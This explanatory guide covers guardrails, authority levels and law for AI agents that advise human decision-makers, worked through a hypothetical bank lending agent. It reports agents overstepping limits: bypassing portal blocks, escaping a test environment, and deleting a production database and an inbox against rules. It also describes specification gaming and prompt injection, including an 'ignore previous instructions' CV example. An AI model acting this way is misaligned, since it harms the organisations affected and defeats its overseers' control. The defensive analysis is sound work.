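# Guardrails for AI agents that advise human decision-makers

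## What an advisory AI agent does, and where it can go wrong

An advisory AI agent is a software system that gathers evidence on a question, analyses it and recommends a course of action to a human decision-maker, who has the authority to make the decision and answers for it. Tony Bader, a technology executive, opens the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) with three people in this position: a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Guardrails keep such an arrangement safe enough to use. In the wide sense, a guardrail is any technical or organisational measure that limits, checks or records what an agent does or how its advice is used, such as a block on outgoing connections or a rule that a second officer must read certain files.

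In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 1,000 consumer loan applications a week. An agent reads each file and writes a memo recommending approval or refusal, and a loan officer decides. Of the 1,000 memos, 40 (4%) contain an error that should change the decision. The officers together have 100 hours a week for review. If they divide that time evenly, they have six minutes per file, and the 40 flawed memos look like the other 960.

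### From language model to agent

The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model takes in some text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of one, then adds that token to the text and predicts again. It produces summaries, arguments and computer code by repeating this step. On its own, a model can only generate text, so it cannot open a loan file or look up a debt.

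Tools fill that gap. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request, such as a search of the bank's file store or a query to a credit bureau. The model produces text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model works. The harness can also refuse a request that the model should not have made. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as engineering, because the model's effects on the outside world pass through it.

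Many tools connect to systems that accept only known callers, so the agent also needs credentials. These are passwords, keys or tokens that identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. The credit bureau's computer accepts a valid key whether it comes from an officer, the agent or a thief.

These parts work together in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For one loan file the loop might run like this:

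1. The harness gives the model a goal: recommend approval or refusal of this application under the bank's lending rules.
2. The model writes a plan: confirm the income, find existing debts, compare the repayments with what is left over.
3. The model requests a tool, in this case the file store, to fetch the applicant's payslips.
4. The harness runs the search and returns the text of the payslips.
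5. The payslips show a change of employer in March, which the plan did not foresee, so the model's next step is to request the new employment contract.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model writes the memo. This system is an agent under the definition in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), because the model chooses its own steps. In what Anthropic calls a workflow, programmers fix the steps in advance. A bank can therefore list every query that a workflow will ever send, but for an agent it can list only the queries that it permits.

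Errors can also accumulate over a long loop. Suppose that a file takes 20 steps, that each step goes right with probability *p*, that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. The memo is then sound with probability *p*²⁰. If *p* is 0.99, about 82% of memos are sound, which leaves roughly 180 bad ones in 1,000. To get down to the bank's 40, *p* has to reach about 0.998, or one failure in about 490 steps. Real loops don't fit these assumptions exactly, because an agent sees the results of its steps and sometimes corrects itself, while one early misreading can spoil everything after it. Still, a system that rarely fails at any one step can produce several wrong memos every working day.

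### Advice that involves action

Official writing on AI tends to separate advising from acting. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act to achieve goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It similarly contrasts generative AI, which typically makes content for people to use, with agentic AI, which can plan and act without human intervention.

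The bank's agent both advises and acts. It writes a memo that changes nothing until an officer signs it. But to write the memo, the agent queries the bank's databases, runs code on the bank's computers to calculate repayments, and sends the applicant's name and date of birth to a credit bureau. In many countries a full credit search stays on the applicant's record, where other lenders can see it, so an agent that repeats a failed search three times may do the applicant some harm before anyone reads its advice.

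An AI agent can overstep its limits while gathering evidence. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine went to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to the Australian government's account, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI said its models had tried to look up answers and had taken "actions we did not intend". Its review found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The government learned of the incident only when OpenAI notified it on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will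 also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Ministers gave their account before the forensic investigation had finished, and one incident cannot show how often agents behave this way. It does show that an agent given a research task can intrude on an outside organisation, even when nobody has asked it to change or break into anything. The word "advisory" describes how people use an agent's output. The agent's actions while producing that output are limited by its authority level, which is the set of things it may read, contact and change without a person's approval.

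### One recommendation, from question to decision

An agent's errors can start with the wording of its task. Suppose the bank instructs its agent to "assess whether this applicant can repay". An experienced officer would also check whether the documents are genuine and whether the bank's rules allow the loan, but the instruction mentions neither. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents given ambiguous tasks can depart from what people expected, and that an agent may satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because the updates require restarts. Similarly, a lending agent told to keep defaults low might recommend refusing every borderline applicant. These errors are hard to see in a memo because every fact in it may be correct.

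The evidence the agent gathers next can be incomplete. If it searches the credit bureau under a person's married name and the debts are recorded under an earlier one, the search returns nothing, which looks the same as a clean record. The agent can also invent evidence, because language models sometimes produce plausible statements with no basis, known as hallucinations. The six agencies attribute this to training that rewards output resembling what people rate highly and does not teach a model to recognise when a query is beyond its knowledge. Tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. An agent with access to the right documents may still fill a gap with what the model absorbed in training, often with no sign of this in the output.

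Someone may also plant text in the material an agent reads, which the agent then wrongly treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system that scores CVs to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A loan applicant could similarly hide instructions in a payslip by using white text on a white background.

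The attack works because the bank's instructions and the applicant's payslip reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so he thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely. Developers can make it rarer and limit its effects. Anthropic concedes that its own layers of defence are no guarantee, although it has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

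An agent can analyze sound evidence incorrectly. It might count a one-off bonus as regular salary, or write a short program that treats a weekly repayment as a monthly one. Rerunning the file will not necessarily expose the mistake, because both runs may contain it. An agent can also act differently when given the same prompt again, and if the two runs disagree, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which run to believe.

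An agent can also mislead through how it presents its advice. If a memo opens with "Approve" and mentions only in its last line that the credit bureau returned no record, a hurried reader will miss the crucial fact. Bader argues in World Economic Forum commentary that much of the choosing happens at this stage, because a system that has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set a default has shaped the decision before anyone approves it. The commentary is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible, since an officer who reads only the memo cannot weigh a document it leaves out.

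The officer's decision is the last chance to catch any of this, and it is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. How strong that tendency is in practice is a question for experiments, but it might take hold at the bank because careful checking mostly confirms that the agent was right, and the officer has six minutes. If the bad memos fall at random, an officer who carefully checks ten in a row will find all ten sound about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If the officers simply signed every memo, the bank would make 40 wrong decisions a week.

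Side effects on other systems can occur at any stage, and reviewing the memo does little to catch them. Extra credit searches remain on the applicant's record even if the recommendation is right or the officer overrules it. A web search for the applicant's employer may have disclosed the applicant's salary outside the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that tools can operate outside what an organisation monitors, so a leak through a faulty tool may go unnoticed.

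The table sets each failure beside the guardrail meant for it.

| Where it goes wrong | In the loan example | Guardrail meant for it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The instruction omits the bank's lending rules | A written task with explicit limits; the agent stops and asks when the task is unclear |
| Missing evidence | A search under the wrong surname finds no debts | A list of required sources; the memo must flag every search that returned nothing |
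| Invented evidence | The memo gives an income that no document supports | A source reference for each key fact, which software compares with the file |
| Planted evidence (prompt injection) | Hidden text in a payslip demands approval | Treating applicants' documents as untrusted; few tools within reach while the agent reads them |
| The analysis | A bonus counts as salary | Recalculation by ordinary software; a second, independent check |
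| The presentation | The missing credit record appears in the last line | A fixed memo format that puts gaps and contrary evidence first |
| The human decision | The officer signs without opening the file | A review checkpoint, where work stops until a person has examined it, with enough time and evidence to disagree |
| Side effects | Repeated credit searches; salary data in a web query | Least privilege: only the access the present task needs, for only as long as it needs it; approval before unusual outside contact |
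| Any of these, discovered late | A refused applicant complains a year later | An audit trail: a protected record from which others can reconstruct what the agent and the people did |

The six agencies' guidance covers much of the right-hand column in some form, recommending source references, validation of outputs, minimal access, human approval and thorough logs. But it is security guidance, and its advice on human review is mostly about which actions need approval, who sets that requirement and who answers for errors. It offers less help in judging whether the person who approves is likely to notice a mistake.

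### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Software developers often use the word "guardrails" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for programmers, uses it for automatic checks on a model's inputs, outputs or tool use. Its example is a customer-support agent with a check that blocks requests for help with mathematics homework. The manual treats human review as a separate control, which pauses the agent until a person or a policy approves or rejects a sensitive action. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists guardrails as one of many practices, alongside isolation and phased deployment.

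A supplier who promises a bank an agent with "guardrails" may mean only filters, and most rows of the table need something more. A filter can stop a memo that contains another customer's account number, but a memo that treats a bonus as salary contains nothing forbidden and will pass unless someone has written a check for that mistake. A check can also miss a problem because of where it runs. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the agent fetches a payslip halfway through its work, the hidden text inside arrives after the input check has run, and only a check attached to the tool that fetched the payslip would examine it on the way in.

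## Deciding which tasks to give the agent and how much authority

Filters and review checkpoints reduce the risk of tasks already assigned to the agent, but an organisation has more control earlier, when it chooses the task. It can make that choice in five steps: describe the decision, compare the agent with the alternatives, set an authority level, write down exactly what that level permits, and name a person accountable for the arrangement. Any step may show that the agent should do less than planned, or that the organisation does not need an agent.

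### Describing the decision

The bank should first consider the loan decision without the agent. A wrong approval leaves an applicant with a debt they cannot afford and the bank with a likely loss. A wrong refusal falls almost entirely on the applicant, who may lose a flat or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank can reverse a refusal a week later, though somebody else may have taken the flat by then. It cannot reverse an approval once the applicant has spent the money. A consumer loan can usually wait a day or two, so officers have only six minutes per file because of the bank's staffing, which it could change.

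The bank will discover only some of these errors. When a borrower who cannot afford a loan starts missing payments, the bank learns that it made a mistake. But if it refuses somebody who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to reveal the error. Even if all 40 flawed memos in a week wrongly recommended refusal and the officers signed every one, the bank's default figures would not get worse. A bank that judges its agent by defaults alone would therefore miss wrongful refusals. It needs to know this before launch, because it will have to look for them deliberately.

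The description should also specify what kind of question the agent will answer. CSET, a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, has studied AI systems that support military commanders and separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Engineers can calculate where a missile will land because they understand the mechanism and can measure it, but nobody has an equally good model of what an enemy will do. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to tossing a fair coin, where a thousand tosses will establish the odds very precisely but leave the next toss uncertain. They recommend extra scrutiny for systems that forecast human behaviour. They also suggest safer wording for the output, such as reporting that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators instead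 of announcing a 90% chance of an uprising.

Whether a person will repay a loan is also a question about human behaviour. A loan officer can check a memo's claim that the applicant's income covers the repayments with a tenth left over, but not a claim that the applicant will repay. So the bank does better to define the agent's task as confirming income, listing debts, applying the lending rules and reporting gaps. A narrow definition also helps with testing. Probasco and colleagues warn about products that companies market as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users will use them for tasks that nobody has tested. Similarly, a loan officer who can chat with the lending agent might start asking it about tax law.

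### Comparing the agent with the alternatives

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider the full range of solutions for a repetitive task, including reducing or abolishing a low-value process. If the bank's officers spend much of their time chasing missing payslips, a web form that refuses incomplete applications may save more hours than an agent would, and it cannot misread a contract. The next option is a workflow that runs a fixed series of queries and then an affordability calculation, which may be enough for the many applicants who have one employer and a regular salary. The agent has an advantage on files where each step depends on what the last one found, such as the file of the applicant who changed employer in March.

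If an agent still looks useful, the bank should compare its errors with those of the present process. Both the agent and the officers would fail a comparison with perfection. Suppose that officers working without the agent wrongly decide 30 applications in 1,000. The agent's memos contain 40 errors in 1,000, which sounds worse, but officers will detect some of them. Call the share they detect *c*, the catch rate. If the officers correct every error they detect and never spoil a sound memo, the number of wrong decisions is

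40 × (1 − *c*).

If the officers catch 50% of the agent's errors, 20 wrong decisions remain, which is fewer than under the bank's old process. If they catch only 10%, 36 remain, and the bank is worse off than before. The break-even catch rate is 25%. More generally, if the old process produces *b* errors and the agent produces *a*, the break-even rate is 1 − *b*/*a*. This rate is negative when the agent makes fewer errors than the people did, so the bank would end up with fewer wrong decisions even if officers approved every recommendation.

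The calculation depends on the organisation's own error rate, which many organisations have never measured. The bank could estimate its rate by asking experienced officers to decide a sample of old files again without seeing the original decisions. It should also sort the errors by kind, because two processes with the same number of errors can treat a particular group very differently. Thirty officers' mistakes probably scatter across many sorts of applicant, since different people get different things wrong. An agent that misreads weekly payslips will misread them every time, so its errors fall repeatedly on people paid by the week.

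### An authority ladder

Once the bank has a task worth giving to an agent, it has to decide what the agent may read, contact and change. In the September 2026 FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, AI adoption consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes that US government agencies sort systems by what they can reach and change, and increase the controls at each level.

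| Level | What the system may do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory AI | Read approved information, analyse it and propose outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting | Ordinary controls on data, privacy and accuracy, with human review |
| Bounded agent | Take reversible actions inside a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, least privilege, a full log of actions, approval before it enters higher-impact systems |
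| Consequential agent | Run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks, communicate externally without review, alter important records, or make decisions with legal, financial, security or operational consequences | Independent evaluation of capability and security, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, rapid withdrawal of credentials, tested plans for incidents |

Tsipursky's main evidence is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent in an internal evaluation of hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept searching until it found a chain of weaknesses it could exploit. The weaknesses were familiar, such as excessive privileges and credentials that stayed valid for too long. That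 supports his view that an organisation should ask what an agent can reach before it asks how clever the model is. However, an evaluation of hacking ability is very different from the work of a lending office, so the incident indicates how bad a failure can get but not how often failures happen.

Under Tsipursky's criteria, the bank's lending agent belongs above the lowest level because it sends an applicant's name and date of birth to a credit bureau without anyone reading the message first. He lists communicating externally without review as a criterion for consequential agents. The bank might still assign the agent to the lowest level if it assumes that the agent only writes memos.

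The bank can reduce the agent's authority again by redesigning the task. Ordinary software could send the credit query in a fixed format, using the details on the application form, and place the reply in the file before the agent starts work. The agent would then need no connection to the bureau and could not send personal data to anyone. This would be somewhat less convenient, because the agent could no longer try a second surname when the first search returned nothing. It would have to flag the empty result and leave the new search to an officer.

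### When the advice itself is the danger

Even an agent with no outside connections can contribute to a disaster if its advice is wrong and somebody follows it. Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways make this case about armed forces in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Military decision-support systems analyse intelligence, recommend targets and present commanders with ranked courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not these systems. They think officials have given decision-support systems little scrutiny in the mistaken belief that a system which only advises will leave human judgement intact.

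A military targeting example shows how an AI system's advice can steer a decision. Analysts ask the system to find targets, and it returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of the harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh that estimate, and a human authorises the strike. But the system chose which targets to list, their order and the figures attached to them, and the people have little time to check any of this.

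This targeting system could sit at the bottom of Tsipursky's ladder, alongside a tool that summarises policy memos, because it reads approved information and proposes outputs while a person remains responsible for acting. Agencies could then deploy it "broadly" with ordinary controls. Tsipursky does include human review among those controls, and he wants controls to match the stakes. But his levels are based on what the software can do by itself and don't account for what people will do because of it.

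Researchers have observed the technical failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list, but only in experiments. The memo claims only that these failures could plausibly affect military operations, and it does not document a strike that went wrong because of a faulty recommendation. Their point about classification still holds, because it depends on how serious an error would be and on who could detect it in time.

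The bank can address both arguments by rating the agent twice, once for its reach and once for the harm that would result if someone followed its bad advice.

| | Bad advice does little harm | Bad advice does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow reach** | An assistant that summarises the staff travel policy | A lending agent that reads a prepared file; a targeting system with no outside connections |
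| **Wide reach** | An agent that books rooms and emails visitors | A lending agent that searches the web and queries credit bureaus itself |

An agent with wide reach needs limits on its access, and if its advice could cause harm, it also needs checks on the memo and a reviewer with enough time to disagree. The lending agent needs strong review even after the bank removes every outside connection, because the applicant's loan still depends on what the agent writes.

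An agent's practical authority can also grow while its permissions stay the same. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to those reports, people checked the systems' output extensively before October 2023, but a policy change afterwards removed the case-by-case review. This gave the recommendations more weight, and the software needed no new access. The same would happen at the bank if managers told officers to "trust the memo" during a busy month. The bank should therefore treat a cut in review time as an increase in the agent's authority and require the same approval for it.

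### The authority statement and its owner

Tsipursky recommends that every agent have an authority statement listing the agent's credentials, network reach, right to run code, access to data, ability to communicate externally, and the actions it may take without human approval. For the lending agent, the bank might write the statement below, which adds lines on purpose, prohibited actions and ownership to his list. The lines on prohibited actions and ownership follow the six agencies' advice to set explicit "do-not-do" rules and to define who owns the risk.

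| Entry | Lending agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check income, debts and the lending rules for one application, and write a memo |
| Credentials | Its own read-only account, which expires when the file closes; never an officer's password |
| Data | The applicant's file, including the credit report that ordinary software has already fetched |
| Network reach | The file store and the calculation environment; no web access |
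| Code | Repayment calculations in an isolated environment |
| External communication | None |
| Actions without approval | Read the file, calculate, save a draft memo |
| Prohibited actions | Change a customer record, contact the applicant, issue a decision |
| Owner and next review | Chief credit officer; after three months, or sooner if the model, a tool or a loan product changes |

Software has to enforce each line of a written statement, because the statement alone can't restrict the agent. But writing it makes the bank notice permissions that nobody chose. The six agencies describe a fictional company that gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and payment systems "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can then do everything the procurement agent can.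 A review date in the statement would at least prompt the company to ask why an agent that compares suppliers can also approve payments.

The owner is responsible for whether the bank should use the agent at all, and with which permissions, while each loan officer answers for the decisions she signs. The owner needs the power to suspend the agent without asking the team whose targets depend on it. A head of sales would be a poor choice, because suspending the agent would hurt the figures the bank judges him by. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent itself, should determine when the agent needs human approval.

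### Preparing the people who will use it

CSET recommends several measures for military units that use decision-support systems, and most of them fit a bank with little change. One is that commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system. Probasco and colleagues explain that these conditions need revisiting because models can fail when circumstances change. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Similarly, the lending agent might do well on salaried applicants but badly once the bank introduces a product for the self-employed. The bank should specify in advance which changes will require it to stop using the agent until somebody has tested it again.

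Operators should also train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. For loan officers, an examination that asks them to find the kinds of error the agent makes in sample memos would reveal much more than a quiz on the principles of responsible AI.

CSET also recommends that units certify themselves repeatedly, because the environment and the software both change. The certificate covers the people and the system working together. At the bank, two branches could use the same agent and get very different results if one gives its officers six minutes per file and the other gives them three. The branch with three minutes might fail even though the software had passed every test.

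Each unit should have a responsible AI officer who shares knowledge about the system, reports incidents to a higher authority and keeps a record of flaws and user mistakes. Armed forces already have similar posts for weapons and workplace safety. Probasco and colleagues would like the military to publish at least some of its incident reports so that other forces and civilian organisations can avoid the same mistakes.

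These recommendations come from reasoning about known weaknesses and from analogy with existing safety programmes. CSET and its researchers report no trials in which certified units caught more errors than uncertified ones, so the bank should check whether its own training raises the share of errors caught.

### The dispute over pace

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued by six agencies in May 2026, advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, contains the same sentence. The agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature.

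The agencies are cautious partly because they doubt current testing. Evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and they reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. Agents may also behave differently during testing. If the agencies are right, a good test result is weak evidence that an agent can safely be given a sensitive task.

Read literally, the advice rules out the lending agent, which handles people's financial records and influences whether they can borrow. But the agencies do not define "low-risk", and other parts of their guidance are hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition. They recommend human approval, combined with agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions", which would be pointless if agents were never involved in such actions. They also tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand access in phases,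 so the bank could reasonably read the advice as a rule about where to start. Even so, a bank whose first agent works on loan decisions has gone beyond that advice, and the agent's owner should record why.

Others worry more that agents will be adopted too slowly. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (May 2026), Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that rapid adoption would make companies more productive and government more efficient, but that security fears are holding it back. They call these fears legitimate and recount how an agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions, and how another began deleting the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. They want the US government to promote security standards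 for developers, publish clear guidance on deployment and fund research into reliability.

Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, writes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that some restrictions in commercial models make no sense for an army, such as those that discourage users from killing people. But she argues that if the military removes them all without suitable replacements, it exposes itself to hackers and its own disgruntled staff. She sees guardrails as a way to keep adoption on track. Tsipursky agrees, and adds that leaders delegate more authority when they understand an agent's limits and know they can stop it.

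Better security plausibly speeds adoption, but the evidence for this is thin. Crovitz and colleagues rely on a statement by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that security concerns "hinder adoption today". Tsipursky cites an analysis of replies to a government request for information on agent security, in which respondents broadly agreed that such concerns were a barrier. People who answer such a request are likely to care about security. Even if they are right about the barrier, their answers don't show how much adoption would follow from removing it, since an organisation may also hold back because an agent would save it very little.

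The two sides agree on much, including phased introduction and limited access, but they start from different assumptions. The agencies assume that most organisations can wait without losing much, and that current tests cannot reliably show when a sensitive task has become safe. Crovitz and colleagues assume that agents are already valuable enough to be worth securing, and that good standards could arrive quickly. Neither side estimates how much organisations would lose by waiting.

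An organisation can estimate the effect of delay for a single task. Suppose the bank considers waiting 26 weeks. If its officers would catch half of the agent's errors, the new process would produce 20 wrong decisions a week instead of the present 30, so waiting would lead to 260 more wrong decisions. If they would catch only a tenth, the new process would produce 36 a week, so waiting would prevent 156. Whether the bank should wait therefore depends on the catch rate, which it can estimate before launch by giving officers old files with known errors. It can also count the agent's errors in shadow mode, running it on real cases without showing its output to the officers who decide them. Half a year of these tests would take some time, but would give the bank a much better basis for deciding than the assumptions of those who favour speed or caution.

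### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, giving advice can be enough to put a system in the high-risk category, the strictest for permitted uses. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals as a high-risk use, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 6 allows an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A supplier probably could not claim this exception by arguing that the agent's memo only helps the officer prepare to decide, because the Act withdraws the exception from any system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling includes automated processing that evaluates a person's economic situation, as the lending agent does.

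The high-risk label creates duties for both the provider, which is the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own agent has both sets of duties.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 turns to the deployer:

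- The bank must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor how the system works and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data are relevant to the purpose.
- It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system when that system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. The phrase "assist in making decisions" covers an advisory agent directly.
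- It must keep the system's logs, subject to special rules for financial institutions.

These articles require an officer who is competent and has the authority to disagree, but they set no minimum catch rate or time per file. A bank could train its officers, warn them about automation bias, give them six minutes per file and still miss most of the 40 errors. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that effective oversight. An applicant's lawyer could argue from the word "support" in Article 26 that six minutes is too little.

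The bank has longer to prepare than the Act originally allowed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. A compliance team can find the exact current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text.

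During the delay, the General Data Protection Regulation still gives applicants some protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The rule may therefore still cover the lending agent if, in practice, the officer signs whatever the memo recommends.

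In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework that ties an agent's risk to the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and how autonomously it works. It suggests that organisations limit that scope from the start. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with case studies and material on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

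In the United States, the requirements depend largely on who uses the agent. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. That test is based on the influence of the advice, so it would cover some systems that Tsipursky places on his lowest level. The White House can replace the memorandum at any time, so an agency should confirm the current text before relying on it. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information on agent security, which imposes no duties.

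Neither the memorandum nor the request governs a private lender. But an American bank must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. An officer who refuses a loan on the agent's recommendation can't just give "the system advised against it" as the reason. She has to know which debt, income figure or lending rule led to the refusal, so the agent's memo has to include that information in a form she can check.

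## Limiting what the agent can read, contact and change

Software must enforce the limits in the bank's authority statement, because an agent can break a written rule. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent had been given written rules against destructive actions, but it also had a credential that allowed them.

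### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume. The newest backup that Crane could then restore was three months old. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next day, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their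 bookings.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid. When customers deleted volumes through its website, Railway kept the volumes for 48 hours in case of a mistake, but it deleted them without that delay when the request came from software. Railway has since recovered the data and now applies the delay to both kinds of request.

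Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Each man has a reason to blame the other's company, but by both accounts the token could do far more than its job required.

Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless somebody asked for them, but these rules did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause, but it does suggest that the rules were in the text the model was working from. Crane concludes that "System prompts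 are advisory, not enforcing". A token limited to domains or a workspace that did not contain the token would have stopped the deletion. A delay on deletions would have made it reversible.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to predict from, so it makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop the action if the model requests it anyway. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the database will refuse a delete request whatever the model generates. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) finds a related weakness in checks that developers build into the agent's own program, because an agent that can write code may write code that bypasses them.

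The remaining probability matters because an attacker can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through planted text. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant of the 13 models to 8.5% against the least. If each attempt on the bank had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures. A gang could also spread 200 applications among the 52,000 that the bank receives in a year. Newer models may be more resistant than the ones in the competition, but the bank would be relying on a failure rate that it cannot verify for attacks nobody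 has tried yet.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold, and the network should stop data from leaving. The model's instructions still help by keeping routine work on course and reducing the number of requests the other controls must refuse.

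### Building the limits in order

The bank should first give the agent its own identity. If the agent logs in as a loan officer, it inherits all the officer's permissions, including signing loans, and the file store can't distinguish the agent's file access from the officer's. OpenAI recommends that each request identify the agent, the task and the person the agent is working for. The file store can then give the agent less access than the officer has.

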